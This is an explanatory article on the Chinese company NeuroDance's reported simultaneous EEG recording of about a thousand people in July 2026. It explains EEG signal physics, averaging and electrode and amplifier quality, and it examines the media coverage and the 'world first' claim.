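# China's synchronous EEG recording of about a thousand people in July 2026

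## What EEG measures and what was announced

On 22 July 2026 NeuroDance (神舞科技, in full Guangdong NeuroDance Technology Co., Ltd.), a Chinese maker of brain-wave recording devices, recorded about 1,000 people in several cities at the same time during a product launch in Beijing. It used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity as small voltages between electrodes on the scalp. The state broadcaster CCTV called the recording a world first, in a report that the business news outlet 第一财经 carried as *中国脑机接口重要突破 首次实现跨地域上千人同步脑电信号采集* (2026). The stated purpose was to collect data for training AI models on brain signals. An investor note on a finance site, 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记* (2026), placed the participants in Beijing and Guangdong province and described the event as a test of collecting data at scale. The note cautioned that collecting the data did not mean that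 a trained AI model existed or that the technology could accurately read a person's specific thoughts.

### Where the signal comes from

The English physician Richard Caton recorded electrical activity from the exposed brains of monkeys and rabbits in 1875. Hans Berger made the first recording from a human scalp in 1924, according to *Time is of the Essence*, a review of EEG in language research.

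Nerve cells signal one another in two electrical steps. A cell sends a short pulse, the action potential, along its output fibre. Where the fibre meets another cell, at a synapse, the pulse releases chemicals that open channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Charged particles flow through and shift that cell's voltage. This slower shift, the postsynaptic potential, produces most of what EEG picks up, even though action potentials are much larger. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* gives 70–110 millivolts for action potentials and 0.1–10 for postsynaptic potentials. A scalp electrode is too far from any one cell to register it alone, so it picks up only the sum over a great many. Action potentials last about 0.3 milliseconds and hardly ever coincide in neighbouring cells, while postsynaptic potentials last 10–20 milliseconds, so they overlap and add up.

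The cells must also point the same way. Pyramidal cells make up about two-thirds of the neurons in the cortex, according to *Mind the gap*, a review of EEG-based interfaces. Each has a long branch that reaches towards the brain's surface. When positive ions enter the cell near the tip of that branch, the fluid outside becomes slightly negative there, and current flows back out of the cell lower down. The cell then acts like a tiny battery with one pole near the surface and the other deeper in. Neighbouring pyramidal cells are parallel, so their fields reinforce each other, whereas the fields of cells pointing in random directions would largely cancel out. *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a review of combining EEG with optical brain imaging, estimates that tens of thousands of pyramidal cells must still be active together to produce a signal at the scalp.

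Fluid, a tough membrane called the dura, the skull and the skin lie between the cortex and the electrode. These layers weaken the electric field and spread it sideways, leaving only microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the scalp. *Characterizing and Modulating Brain Circuitry through Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Combined with Electroencephalography* explains that the field still reaches the scalp with no measurable delay. EEG can therefore follow changes from one millisecond to the next.

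EEG has poor spatial resolution. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* gives a figure of 10–20 millimetres, even with many electrodes, and describes the signal as coming from the surface of the cortex. Adding electrodes helps only up to a point, because different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same voltages outside it.

### Implanted electrodes

Surgeons can place electrodes beneath the skull. Microelectrodes inside the brain can record the action potentials of single cells, but researchers rarely use them in people because they require surgery, according to *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI*. Flat arrays laid on the cortex cause less damage and still record enough detail to synthesise speech or decode movement. Most have contacts millimetres wide; an experimental array described in Tsinghua University's *4096-Channel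 Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Electrode Array Developed by Xing Sheng’s Research Group* (2026) has 4,096 channels. A less invasive option is to place the electrode on top of the dura without opening it. China's medical regulator approved an implant of this kind, the NEO system for restoring hand function, in March 2026 (Tao, 2026, *China's brain-computer interface industry*).

Implants record better signals than EEG, but few people have them. Beinao-1 (北脑一号), a Chinese implant with 128 channels, had gone into a little over 40 patients by November 2026 and had run for more than 170,000 hours in total, according to *2026脑机接口大会在京举办 15项标志性成果集中发布* (母, 2026). That is roughly 4,000 hours of operation per patient, though not necessarily of stored data. NeuroDance's approach collects weaker signals, recorded through the skull, from many more people. Its team expected more than a thousand hours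 of EEG from one session, about an hour from each person.

### Channels, frequency bands and artifacts

An EEG device stores a stream of voltage values for each channel. Each value is the voltage between one electrode and a reference electrode elsewhere on the head, so a disturbance at the reference shows up in every channel that uses it. The sampling rate is the number of values stored per second for each channel, and it must be more than twice the highest frequency that researchers want to study. XJTLU's *Wireless EEG Acquisition System* lists a research system with 8 to 64 channels and up to 16,000 values per second. At a more typical rate of 1,000 per second, 64 channels produce about 230 million values an hour.

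Plotted over time, the values form an irregular wave. Researchers usually split it into frequency bands, given in hertz (cycles per second), and measure how strong each band is. The table follows *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* for the four slower bands and *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* for gamma.

| Band | Frequency | Typical size | State that researchers link with it |
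|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | up to 4 Hz | 20–200 µV | deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–7 Hz | 20–100 µV | drowsiness |
| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | 20–60 µV | relaxed wakefulness, especially with eyes closed |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | 2–20 µV | concentration; busy or anxious thinking |
| Gamma | above 32 Hz | usually smaller still | disputed |

The borders between bands are conventions. *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG* starts gamma at 25 Hz, while *Functional analysis within latent states* runs alpha from 7 to 14 Hz and warns that the bands do not correspond to separate functions of the brain. The last column needs the same caution, because stronger beta is consistent with either concentration or worry, and a clenched jaw adds power at the same frequencies.

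The signal from the jaw is an artifact, a part of the recording that does not come from the brain. Blinks are another, and near the forehead they can be several times larger than the alpha rhythm. Mains electricity also adds a hum, at 50 Hz in China. Laboratories lose data to artifacts even with a researcher present. *Self-face recognition under self-implicating threat* recorded 32 students and discarded three because more than a quarter of their trials contained artifacts. *An ERP study on verb bias and thematic role assignment* recruited 44 people and dropped nine who had too few usable trials. At those rates, a thousand recordings would leave about 800 to 900, and a product launch is a harder place to record than a laboratory. The investor note on 中金在线 called for fuller figures on signal quality.

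### Why researchers average

Many of the signals psychologists look for in EEG are smaller than the background. An event-related response is a change in voltage that follows an event, such as a tone or a word, at a roughly constant delay. *An ERP study on verb bias* gives 1–4 µV for a small response and more than 7 µV for a large one. An ordinary alpha rhythm can obscure both.

The remedy is to repeat the event and average. Suppose a tone evokes a response of 2 µV after 300 milliseconds, and everything else in the recording at that moment varies at random around zero, with a standard deviation (a typical size) of 10 µV. In a single trial the noise is five times as large as the response. Now average N trials. The response is the same each time, so it stays at 2 µV. The noise is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and partly cancels. For independent trials the variances (the squares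 of the standard deviations) add, so the sum of N trials has a variance of N × 10². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves 10²/N, and the standard deviation of the average is therefore

10 µV / √N.

With 25 tones, the remaining noise is 2 µV, as large as the response. With 100 it is 1 µV, and with 400 it is 0.5 µV, a quarter of the response. Halving the noise takes four times as many tones. At one tone every two seconds, 400 tones take a little over 13 minutes.

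If the listener blinks after every tone, averaging preserves the blink along with the response. Averaging also makes the response look longer and weaker if the recorded times of the tones are wrong by varying amounts.

Recordings can also be averaged across people. If a thousand people heard a single tone at the same moment, and their recordings were aligned in time, the noise in the average would fall to about 0.3 µV. Because brains differ, the average would blend a thousand somewhat different responses and describe only the group. Each person's recording would still contain a 2 µV response in 10 µV of noise, which matters a good deal for any plan to read one person's state from one stretch of EEG.

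### Recording and brain-computer interfaces

Most of the July coverage presented the event as a breakthrough in brain-computer interfaces. A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands or information for a machine. Recording is only the first stage. Software then has to remove artifacts, pick out useful features of the signal, decode them (infer what the person intends, perceives or feels) and pass the result to a device, usually while the person watches what happens and adjusts.

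China Daily (2026) described a therapy in Tianjin in which a stroke patient in an electrode cap watches a virtual hand close on a screen and imagines making a fist. Electrodes taped to her forearm then stimulate it, and her fingers curl.

NeuroDance's own products illustrate the difference between recording EEG and using it in a brain-computer interface (BCI). World Robot Conference's *脑控飞行控制赛项参赛说明* (2025) describes a drone-flying contest built around the company's ND8 headset, in which the organisers supplied the live EEG data and the drone's control interface, and the teams had to develop the system connecting them. 中山网's *脑控无人机亮相！翠亨这场对接会推动脑机技术产业化落地* (2026) reports an October 2026 demonstration in which company staff wearing a headset made a drone take off, hover and land. Both were uses of a BCI, whereas the July reports mention no participant who controlled anything.

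The label has some basis, because the Chinese industry uses the term broadly. According to 母, a research report presented at a BCI conference in Beijing in November 2026 divided the field into two branches by the direction of information flow. One of them was "sensing", in which information flows out of the brain. By that definition, a recording system belongs to the field even if nobody decodes the signal.

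### How many people an EEG study usually has

The July recording stood out for its number of participants. EEG researchers commonly test one volunteer at a time, since someone has to fit the cap, check the contacts and run the task. For *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, researchers used a text-mining program to collect 1,442 sample sizes from published EEG articles. The mean was 35 people, the median 28 and the most common value 20. Dexter (2026) likewise wrote in *Китай сообщил о прорыве в технологиях интерфейсов «мозг — компьютер»* that a few dozen volunteers were the norm before NeuroDance's event.

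Samples of that size can reveal a large effect that nearly everyone shares. They are much less reliable for comparing groups, because individuals differ far more from one another than the groups do on average. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* tested this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from a large collection of recordings, 1,000 times at each size from 10 to about 550 people per group, and comparing the alpha power of autistic people with that of a control group. With 30 people per group, a common size in such work, the autistic group had higher alpha power in some draws, lower in others and no different in the rest. In the full data, the control group had higher alpha power.

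A laboratory can get the benefits of a thousand-person sample by recording people over several months. Recording everyone at once saves time, and it matters scientifically when the question is about people experiencing the same event together. A large sample doesn't make up for bad recordings or an unrepresentative group of participants.

### Three claims

The July reports made three claims that need testing. One is that nobody had done this before. CCTV described recording about a thousand people in different regions at the same time, and whether the claim holds may depend on how many of those conditions an earlier recording has to meet.

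Another claim is that the system aligned the recordings to the millisecond. A 10 Hz alpha wave takes 100 milliseconds per cycle, so a 50-millisecond error between two devices would match one person's peaks with another's troughs, while a one-millisecond error would have little effect. Timing error is therefore the right quantity to report, but checking the claim requires measurements of the differences between the devices' clocks over the whole session.

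The most ambitious claim is that such data will let AI identify people's mental states directly from neural signals. *我国脑机接口重磅突破！攻克两大技术难关 全球首次千人跨地域脑电同步采集* (2026), from the technology site 快科技, names attention, fatigue and emotion, and suggests warning tired drivers as one use. To do this, a model would have to work on a driver whose recordings were not in its training data, using a few electrodes on a moving head and without averaging 400 repetitions.

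## What happened on 22 July 2026 and whether it was a first

NeuroDance launched its new products on the afternoon of Wednesday 22 July at the Zhongguancun International Trade Center, in Beijing's main technology district. Some of the audience sat in the hall and others followed online, and people in both groups wore EEG devices. The recording both collected data and demonstrated what the company was selling.

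Zheng Hui founded the company, which develops and builds its devices in Zhongshan, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. Its first EEG product, the wireless ND8, came out on 12 April 2025, according to *Mind-controlled Drones Comes into Reality* (曾, 2025), a piece from the city's overseas publicity centre. The base model cost about a tenth as much as similar foreign equipment. A low price matters for an event like July's, which needs a device for each of about a thousand people.

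The investor note on 中金在线 listed four products at the July launch. The ND1000 is meant for professional use and records EEG together with muscle activity, heartbeat and breathing. The ND8 and ND8 Ultra are portable recorders. The fourth product, a data platform called NeuroAI, pools recordings from many people so that customers can analyse and reuse them. A thousand-person recording is a good advertisement for the platform because customers who record one volunteer at a time have little need for it.

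The ND8 was more than a year old by then, so the "new type" of device in CCTV's report was presumably one of the others, or the system as a whole. CCTV did not name the model. The portable ND8 range would have been the practical choice for a large audience, but the participants may have worn a mixture, because the investor note said the system could align signals from different devices. Anyone who later trains software on the data will need to know which devices were used, because different electrodes or filters affect the signal differently, and those effects can be mistaken for differences between people.

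Fitting the devices must have taken some organising. 曾 reported that a beginner could fly a drone with the ND8 after 10 to 20 minutes of preparation, but some of that time presumably goes on setting up the drone control, which a plain recording doesn't need. If fitting alone takes five minutes, a thousand people need about 83 hours of fitting, and the organisers would need around 170 trained helpers to have everyone ready within half an hour. Alternatively, many participants may have put the devices on themselves, which would be the obvious arrangement for people at home but would make the quality of the contacts harder to control. CCTV did not report who fitted the devices.

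### The industrial setting

The central government had been building up the sector for a year before the launch. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a committee to write standards for brain-computer interfaces, and the following month seven government departments published guidelines that called for a basic system of technology, industry and standards by 2027. According to 中金在线, the guidelines also called for lighter, faster non-implanted devices that use less power, and for better ways of combining different kinds of data. NeuroDance's range closely fits that description. In March 2026 the government work report, which sets out the year's policy priorities, listed brain-computer interfaces as a key future industry for the first time, according to Beijing Review (2026). China Daily reported that they also appear in the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan,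 the state's programme for 2026–30. Guangdong's own plan for the same years sets targets of 100 new companies in the field, 200 equipped hospital wards and services for more than 500,000 patients. Nine days before the launch, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first implantation of the NEO system since its approval in March, which Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) also presented as a global first. A world first can help a young company in this market with investors, customers and local officials, so NeuroDance has a reason to describe the event generously, and its claim needs supporting figures.

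### One television report and its copies

A search for news of the event finds many articles, but most repeat one text. On 23 July 每日经济新闻, a business newspaper, posted it at 17:40 and credited CCTV's finance channel. 第一财经 posted the same wording at 17:41, and the finance portal 东方财富网 at 17:42. The Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社) followed the next morning with a lightly edited version and two stills from the CCTV broadcast, one showing the device and the other captioned as the thousand-person recording. Because all four outlets repeat CCTV, they count as one source. None of these articles quotes a participant or an outside scientist.

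CCTV's short text cited the development team as its source for the two technical achievements, small devices that remain accurate and timing that stays accurate despite network delays. But it stated without attribution that nobody in the world had done this before, and it named no record body, expert or earlier recording that the new one had beaten.

CCTV also called the people behind the event a Chinese "research team" and named no company, venue or city. The link to NeuroDance comes from the investor note, which gives the same date, number of people and claim about timing, and there is little reason to doubt it. Calling the group a research team makes the announcement of a first sound like scientists reporting a result, with a paper to follow, but a company demonstrating its products at its own launch has no obligation to publish one.

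Other outlets published more detail. The technology site 快科技 ran a longer account just after midnight on 24 July, attributing the news to CCTV. It described over a thousand devices in different cities, a timing algorithm to cancel out differences in network delay, and more than a thousand hours of data from a single session. Besides the warnings for tired drivers, it listed early screening for neurological disease and brain-controlled aids for disabled people as possible uses. Some of these additions appear elsewhere, which suggests a common source longer than the circulated text, perhaps the broadcast itself. For example, the remark that earlier EEG experiments were mostly small tests at a single site appears in 快科技's article and, nearly word for word in translation, in Zhitong Finance's *Hong Kong Stock Concept Tracking*.

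Zhitong Finance, writing for investors, followed the news with a forecast that China's brain-computer interface market would pass 5 billion yuan in 2026 and 15 billion by 2030. It then listed four Hong Kong-listed companies. NeuroDance was not among them, and Zhitong mentioned no link between the four and the recording except that they all work in or near the same field.

The investor note of 25 July was more careful than the news reports, though both were written for investors. It advised readers to distinguish between a technical demonstration, sales to researchers, registration as a medical device, large orders and actual revenue. The 22 July event was a technical demonstration.

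### A thousand people or thousands

Some foreign-language reports put the number of people recorded in the thousands. Dexter, writing in Russian on 25 July, used "thousands" in the headline and cited the Chinese technology site ITHome. The English version of Zhitong Finance's report had "thousands of people" in one paragraph and "1,000 people" in the next.

The confusion comes from the phrase 上千人, which means a thousand people or somewhat more. A Chinese writer who meant several thousand would use 数千人 or 几千人. CCTV's text later calls the same achievement 千人级, "on the scale of a thousand people", which confirms the smaller figure. Zhitong Finance's English version evidently translated 上千人 as "thousands" and 千人级 as "1,000", creating a contradiction that was not in the original.

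The reported amount of data changed in the same way. The Chinese accounts gave 上千小时 (a thousand hours or more), but Dexter wrote "thousands of hours".

| Account | Who made the recording | People | Places | Hours from one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV, as carried by 第一财经 | a "research team" | a thousand or more | different regions | no figure |
| 快科技 | a research team | a thousand or more | different cities | a thousand or more |
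| Zhitong Finance | a research team | "thousands" and "1,000" | different regions | no figure |
| Dexter | Chinese scientists | "thousands" | different places | "thousands" |
| 中金在线 | NeuroDance | a thousand or more | Beijing and Guangdong | a thousand or more, expected |

The best-supported figure is about a thousand people. The coverage never gave an exact count, which is a little odd because an organiser with a thousand devices connected to one platform can read the number off a screen.

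The number of hours recorded is less certain than the number of people. Each account that mentions hours describes what a session can or should yield, and none gives a total for 22 July. If a thousand people kept the devices on for only ten minutes of a product launch, they produced about 170 hours of recordings in total. To reach "thousands" of hours, they would have had to wear working devices for an average of at least two hours each.

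The accounts are also vague about the locations. 快科技 reported that the devices were in different cities but named none, while the investor note named only Beijing and Guangdong. The two accounts are compatible, since Guangdong is a province with 21 large cities and the participants there may have been in several of them. The safer reading is that the participants were in at least two distant regions, which is enough to justify the word "cross-regional" in CCTV's headline.

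The accounts don't include the number of people at each place, and the headline would fit very different splits. The recording would have been a serious test of long-distance timing if 500 people were in Beijing and 500 in Guangdong, but mostly a test of whether that many wireless devices can work in one room if 980 were in one hall and 20 elsewhere.

### What a reader would need to check it

The accounts of 23 to 25 July cite no scientific paper and no protocol, the document that sets out who takes part, what they do and how the data will be analysed, so it is unclear what the participants were doing. They may have watched the presentation, sat with their eyes closed or followed a task on their phones. Unless they were all doing the same thing at the same moment, such as watching a film, researchers would have a thousand separate recordings with no shared experience to compare across brains.

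The number of usable recordings is also missing. "A thousand people" could refer to the people who wore a device, the devices that connected to the platform, the devices that stayed connected to the end, or the recordings in which most of the signal came from a brain. Each number is likely to be smaller than the one before. An EEG device with a loose electrode keeps sending values, and its trace on a large display can look as active as a good one.

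According to the investor note, the public demonstration showed signals from different places and devices lining up to the millisecond. An audience cannot confirm this by looking at traces side by side on one time axis, because an error of 20 or 50 milliseconds is too small to see at that scale. The accounts give no measured timing errors.

NeuroDance could fill most of these gaps by publishing a few pages that give the exact number of participants at each site, the length of each recording, the share of recordings that passed a stated quality check, and the distribution of timing errors. It could do this without releasing anybody's brain data.

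### Testing "first in the world"

CCTV's claim combines four conditions: the recording included over a thousand people, was simultaneous, covered more than one region, and was aligned to the millisecond. Researchers had already met several of these conditions separately, some of them long before 2026.

The number of people is the easiest part of the NeuroDance recording to match. *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood* (Hashemi et al., 2016) analysed EEG from 6,029 people who had used the Muse, a four-channel headband sold to consumers for meditation. *Crowdsourcing Neuroscience* (Dikker et al., 2021) reported recordings of thousands of visitors to museums and festivals, made over five years. Both samples were larger than NeuroDance's, but neither group of researchers set out to record everyone at the same time.

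Dikker's team recorded two people at a time. Each pair sat face to face for ten minutes inside an art installation, and lights around them changed according to how similar their brain signals were. The project could add pairs for years without having to synchronise more than two headsets at once.

A closer comparison is *My Virtual Dream*, in which Kovacevic and colleagues (2015) recorded 523 people, about half as many as NeuroDance, in a single night at an arts festival in Toronto. The participants entered a dome in groups of about 20, wore cheap wireless Muse headbands and played a game together by relaxing or concentrating. The team recorded only one group at a time, whereas NeuroDance recorded a crowd about fifty times as large at once.

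China had its own precedent in 2025, when researchers from Tsinghua University recorded EEG from students watching live performances. CGTN's *Brain-computer interface sheds light on how human brain responds to live art* reports that Gao Xiaorong, who directs the university's Neural Engineering Lab, called recording several groups in synchrony at a live venue, with data of laboratory quality, a key breakthrough of the project. The students wore EEG caps and small recorders on their arms, and the equipment sent the data wirelessly to a data centre. The setup, in one theatre, was much like NeuroDance's. CGTN did not report the number of participants.

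| Recording | People in total | People at once | Sites | Channels per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My Virtual Dream*, Toronto | 523 | about 20 | one | 4 |
| Dikker and colleagues | thousands | 2 | museums and festivals | 14 |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 6,029 | not coordinated | wherever the users were | 4 |
| Tsinghua theatre recordings, 2025 | not reported | several groups | live venue | not reported |
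| NeuroDance, July 2026 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | Beijing and Guangdong, at least | not reported |

NeuroDance had far more people recorded together than any other recording in the table with a known figure. If the count is roughly right, the event was probably the largest coordinated EEG recording reported by then.

Recording in several cities at once is an old technique. In *Getting to Know You*, King-Casas and colleagues (2005) had pairs of strangers play an investment game while lying in brain scanners, one in Houston and the other about 2,000 kilometres away in Pasadena. The scanners used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which follows slow changes in blood oxygen, so a network delay of a few dozen milliseconds hardly mattered, though it would for EEG.

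Aligning recordings to the millisecond is also routine when the participants are in one room. A laboratory can send the same electrical pulse to all its recorders and use it to align the data afterwards. Recorders spread across a country share no cable, so their clocks have to be synchronised by other means.

Consumer EEG headbands complicate the claim. Companies have sold them for more than a decade, and many owners meditate with them in the evening. Quite possibly, a thousand owners in dozens of cities have at some point recorded their EEG at the same moment and uploaded it to the same company. Although nobody planned it as an experiment, this would meet the first three of CCTV's conditions and differ from the July event only in the fourth, the quality of the common time axis. A phone's clock is accurate enough to establish that two people meditated during the same minute, but often not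 accurate enough to compare their brain waves peak by peak.

It seems reasonable to exclude the headband users by requiring a single organised session, but CCTV's wording doesn't mention that condition. Many claims of this kind depend on which conditions are chosen. Gao, for example, described the Tsinghua recordings as China's first use of a non-implanted brain-computer interface for neuroscience research at a live performance venue. This may well be true, but each added phrase excludes some possible rivals.

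A meditation retreat, a school or a headset maker could also have fitted a large crowd with EEG devices for publicity and published nothing, in which case scientists would not know about it. Guinness World Records asks for independent witnesses and a documented count before it accepts a mass-participation record. The July reports mention neither a Guinness certificate nor any other outside check.

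CCTV's full claim is plausible, and the size of the crowd is its most convincing part. Whether the event was also a technical first depends on the millisecond alignment of the recordings, and the only evidence for that so far is the team's word and an onstage demonstration.

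## Recording clean signals with small wearable devices

CCTV's report, as 第一财经 carried it, gave no figure to support the team's claim that its smaller device records an accurate signal. Shrinking the electronics is the easier part, because an 84-gram wireless amplifier can now match a desktop model's specifications. Most of the loss in signal quality happens at the scalp, where each electrode has to stay still against skin and hair. Having few electrodes lowers the quality further.

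### Electrode, skin and hair

An EEG electrode converts current carried by ions in the body into current carried by electrons in a wire. It is usually made of silver coated with silver chloride, which allows a steady exchange in both directions. The outermost layer of skin is dry and conducts badly, so laboratory staff clean the scalp and fill the gap between it and the electrode with conductive gel. The contact's remaining opposition to alternating current is its impedance, measured in ohms. 广西电子商务企业联合会's *脑机接口脑电信号采集技术规范* (2025), a voluntary standard for recording EEG, sets a limit of 5,000 ohms (5 kΩ) for wet electrodes. The publisher is a federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi, but Xi'an Jiaotong University and several hospitals helped draft the standard.

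Gel gives the best contact, but it takes time to apply and people have to wash it out of their hair. Neuroelectrics says its *Enobio 8*, a foreign eight-channel wearable, takes 8 to 12 minutes to fit with gel and 1 to 2 minutes with dry electrodes. Fitting a thousand people would therefore take 133 to 200 hours of work with gel, or 17 to 33 hours with dry electrodes, which is a strong reason to avoid gel at an event like July's.

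In *SignBrain*, Meng, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a 160-gram, 16-channel headset that they built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its electrodes sit at the ends of thin plastic claws that pass between the hairs. Each claw ends in a cup holding a sponge wet with salt water, and a ball joint lets the cup tilt until the sponge lies flat on the scalp. The sponges come in three lengths, the longer two for heads that leave a gap of more than 5 or 10 millimetres. Trained staff can fit the headset in under three minutes. In a test on five men and five women, the average impedance stayed below 18 kΩ at every position, but that ceiling is more than three times the Guangxi limit. The women's longer hair made no significant difference. The sponges also dry out in long sessions, which makes the signal drift, so the cups have an opening for adding more salt water.

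Dry electrodes are usually pins or pads that press through the hair onto bare skin. Their impedance is often tens or hundreds of kilohms and changes when the head moves. Pressing them harder improves the contact but becomes uncomfortable over an hour. Some designs put a tiny amplifier in each electrode to boost the weak signal before it travels along a wire. This reduces interference, but it adds cost, uses power, and doesn't help if the electrode has lifted off the skin.

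The reference electrode needs the most care because its signal is subtracted from every channel. SignBrain's reference is at the crown of the head, in the middle of the area it records. An electrode close to the reference picks up much of the same brain activity, and the subtraction removes that shared activity. This affects a compact headband more than a full cap because the headband's electrodes are all near one another. With 64 channels, researchers can instead subtract the average of the whole head after recording. An average of eight channels is a poor substitute, and a single loose electrode distorts it badly.

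### Mains hum

Wiring in the walls couples to the body and makes its voltage rise and fall 50 times a second. This hum can be thousands of times larger than the EEG, but it reaches all the electrodes almost equally. The amplifier magnifies the difference between an electrode and the reference, so most of the hum cancels. Common-mode rejection measures how well the amplifier suppresses a voltage that is the same at both inputs. Engineers give it in decibels (dB), where every 20 dB means another factor of ten:

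remaining hum = original hum ÷ 10^(dB/20).

Suppose the body carries a hum of 100 millivolts, which is 10,000 times as large as a brain signal of 10 µV.

| Common-mode rejection | Hum divided by | Hum left | Compared with a 10 µV brain signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 dB | 10,000 | 10 µV | as large |
| 100 dB | 100,000 | 1 µV | a tenth |
| 120 dB | 1,000,000 | 0.1 µV | a hundredth |

The Guangxi standard requires at least 100 dB. At that level, some hum is still visible in the trace, but a filter can remove it. At 80 dB, the hum would obscure the signal before any filtering.

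The calculation assumes that both electrodes have equally good contact. An amplifier draws a minute current through each contact, and the contact with the higher impedance loses slightly more voltage on the way. The hum then arrives at the two inputs with different sizes, and the amplifier treats the difference as signal. How much gets through depends on the amplifier's input impedance, its own opposition to that current. Roughly,

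added hum = original hum × (difference between the contacts ÷ input impedance).

With gel, the impedances of two contacts might differ by 2 kΩ. An amplifier with an input impedance of 1 gigaohm (a billion ohms) then adds 0.2 µV of hum. If two dry contacts differ by 100 kΩ, the same amplifier adds 10 µV, as much as the brain signal. Improving the amplifier's common-mode rejection from 100 to 120 dB would remove only 0.9 µV. With an input impedance of 10 megohms, the minimum in the Guangxi standard, the dry pair would add 1,000 µV. A person with one loose electrode will therefore get much worse common-mode rejection than the amplifier achieves on a test bench.

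Designers reduce the hum with an extra electrode that feeds an inverted copy of the shared voltage back into the body. SignBrain has this electrode on the forehead. Software can also filter out a narrow band around 50 Hz, along with any brain activity in it. This works well while the hum is steady, but when a dry electrode shifts, the strength of the hum changes and some of the interference spreads to nearby frequencies that the filter doesn't remove.

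### Amplifier noise, resolution and radio

Even with its inputs connected together, an amplifier produces small random voltages. Input noise is the size of these voltages expressed as if they had entered at the electrode. A limit of 1 µV RMS (root mean square, a kind of average size) is common. Noise at this level has little effect on most EEG recordings. The squares of the brain and amplifier voltages add, so background brain activity of 10 µV plus amplifier noise of 1 µV gives √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05 µV. An amplifier with no noise would lower this total by only half a per cent. Amplifier noise matters more for fast gamma activity, where the brain signal at the scalp may itself be smaller than 1 µV.

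The device then filters the signal before converting it to numbers. The filter removes frequencies too high for the sampling rate, which would otherwise appear as false slow waves. The converter divides its voltage range into equal steps, whose size is the resolution. A 16-bit converter has 65,536 steps and a 24-bit converter has about 16.8 million. Over a range of 750 millivolts, 16 bits give steps of 11 µV, which is too coarse for most EEG, while 24 bits give steps of 0.045 µV. A wide range is useful because the contact between metal and skin produces a steady voltage that can be thousands of times larger than the EEG and can exceed the range of a narrower converter.

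A small device may not keep the full precision of its chips. SignBrain uses two 24-bit chips with eight channels each, but Meng and colleagues list a resolution of 0.53 µV over a range of about 35 mV. That is about 66,000 steps, or 16 bits, probably because the headset's processor compresses the values before sending them. Half a microvolt is fine enough for an alpha rhythm, and averaging can recover smaller responses because the background varies by far more than one step.

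The radio also limits how much data a headset can send. SignBrain delivers 976 values per second for each channel over Bluetooth and 2,000 over a USB cable. Either rate is enough for the ordinary frequency bands, but a crowd multiplies the load. A thousand eight-channel headsets, each sending 500 24-bit values per channel every second, would produce 96 million bits per second in a hall where most of the audience also has a phone switched on. When packets collide, the headset must send them again or leave a gap in the recording. Storing a copy inside each headset would solve this, but it would require a memory chip in each one and a lot of work to collect the data afterwards. The Guangxi standard recommends cables and accepts wireless links for people who need to move about. Delays on the radio link also affect the timing of the samples.

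Battery life is less of a concern, because SignBrain runs for more than eight hours, far longer than a product launch. Running on a battery also means the wearer isn't connected to the mains, which is safer and removes one path for electrical hum to enter the recording.

### NeuroDance's devices beside research amplifiers

Neither 中金在线 nor the other launch coverage gives the input noise, common-mode rejection, resolution, sampling rate or electrode type for NeuroDance's ND1000, ND8 or ND8 Ultra. The "8" in the names of the portable models suggests that they have eight channels.

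Other equipment shows what such a list normally contains. The laboratory amplifier in the table is the actiCHamp Plus from the German company Brain Products, listed on HKUST (Guangzhou)'s page *脑电事件相关电位系统*. The wireless research amplifier is the Chinese-made NSW364, listed on XJTLU's equipment page.

| Device | Channels | Most values per second, per channel | Converter | Input noise | Common-mode rejection |
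|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ND8 and ND8 Ultra | probably 8 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| ND1000 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| actiCHamp Plus (laboratory) | 32–128 | 100,000 with 32 channels | 24 bits | 2 µV peak to peak | 100 dB |
| NSW364 (wireless, 84 g) | 8–64 | 16,000 | 24 bits | under 0.4 µV RMS | at least 120 dB |
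| SignBrain (wearable) | 16 | 976 by Bluetooth | 24 bits | at most 1 µV | at least 111 dB |

The two noise figures can't be compared directly because the laboratory amplifier's is a peak-to-peak value and the wireless amplifier's is an RMS value. A peak-to-peak value measures the full range from the lowest point to the highest, which for random noise is around six times the RMS value. The laboratory amplifier's 2 µV is therefore roughly 0.3 µV RMS, about the same as the wireless one. The figures also cover different frequency ranges, up to 35 Hz for the laboratory amplifier and up to 70 Hz for the wireless one, and a wider range lets in more noise.

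The NSW364 weighs 84 grams and has the electrical specifications of laboratory equipment, so NeuroDance's claim about size and accuracy is quite believable for the electronics. The parts for an eight-channel device are also easy to buy. iMotions' *Enobio 8*, a reseller's page for the Neuroelectrics wearable, lists 500 samples per second, 24-bit resolution and noise under 1 µV RMS. If the ND8 falls well short of that, its price or electrodes are a more likely reason than its size.

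The basic ND8 reportedly costs about a tenth as much as its foreign equivalent, but 曾 named no foreign product and gave neither price. The claim evidently comes from the company, and it depends on which product the ND8 is compared with. OpenBCI's *Cyton 生物信号传感电路板(8通道)* lists a foreign eight-channel board, which takes 250 values per second, for 8,459 yuan. A tenth of that would be about 850 yuan, very little for a complete EEG system. The company may have been comparing the ND8 with a finished medical or research system, which includes a cap, software and support and costs far more than a bare circuit board.

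东方财富网's *2026脑机接口十五项标志性成果发布* (2026) lists the ND series among 15 landmark results announced in November 2026 at a conference on brain-computer interfaces in Beijing. According to 母, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, organised the conference. The announcement contains no measurements, so a buyer can treat it as evidence of the company's standing but can't use it to judge noise or electrodes.

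### What few channels rule out

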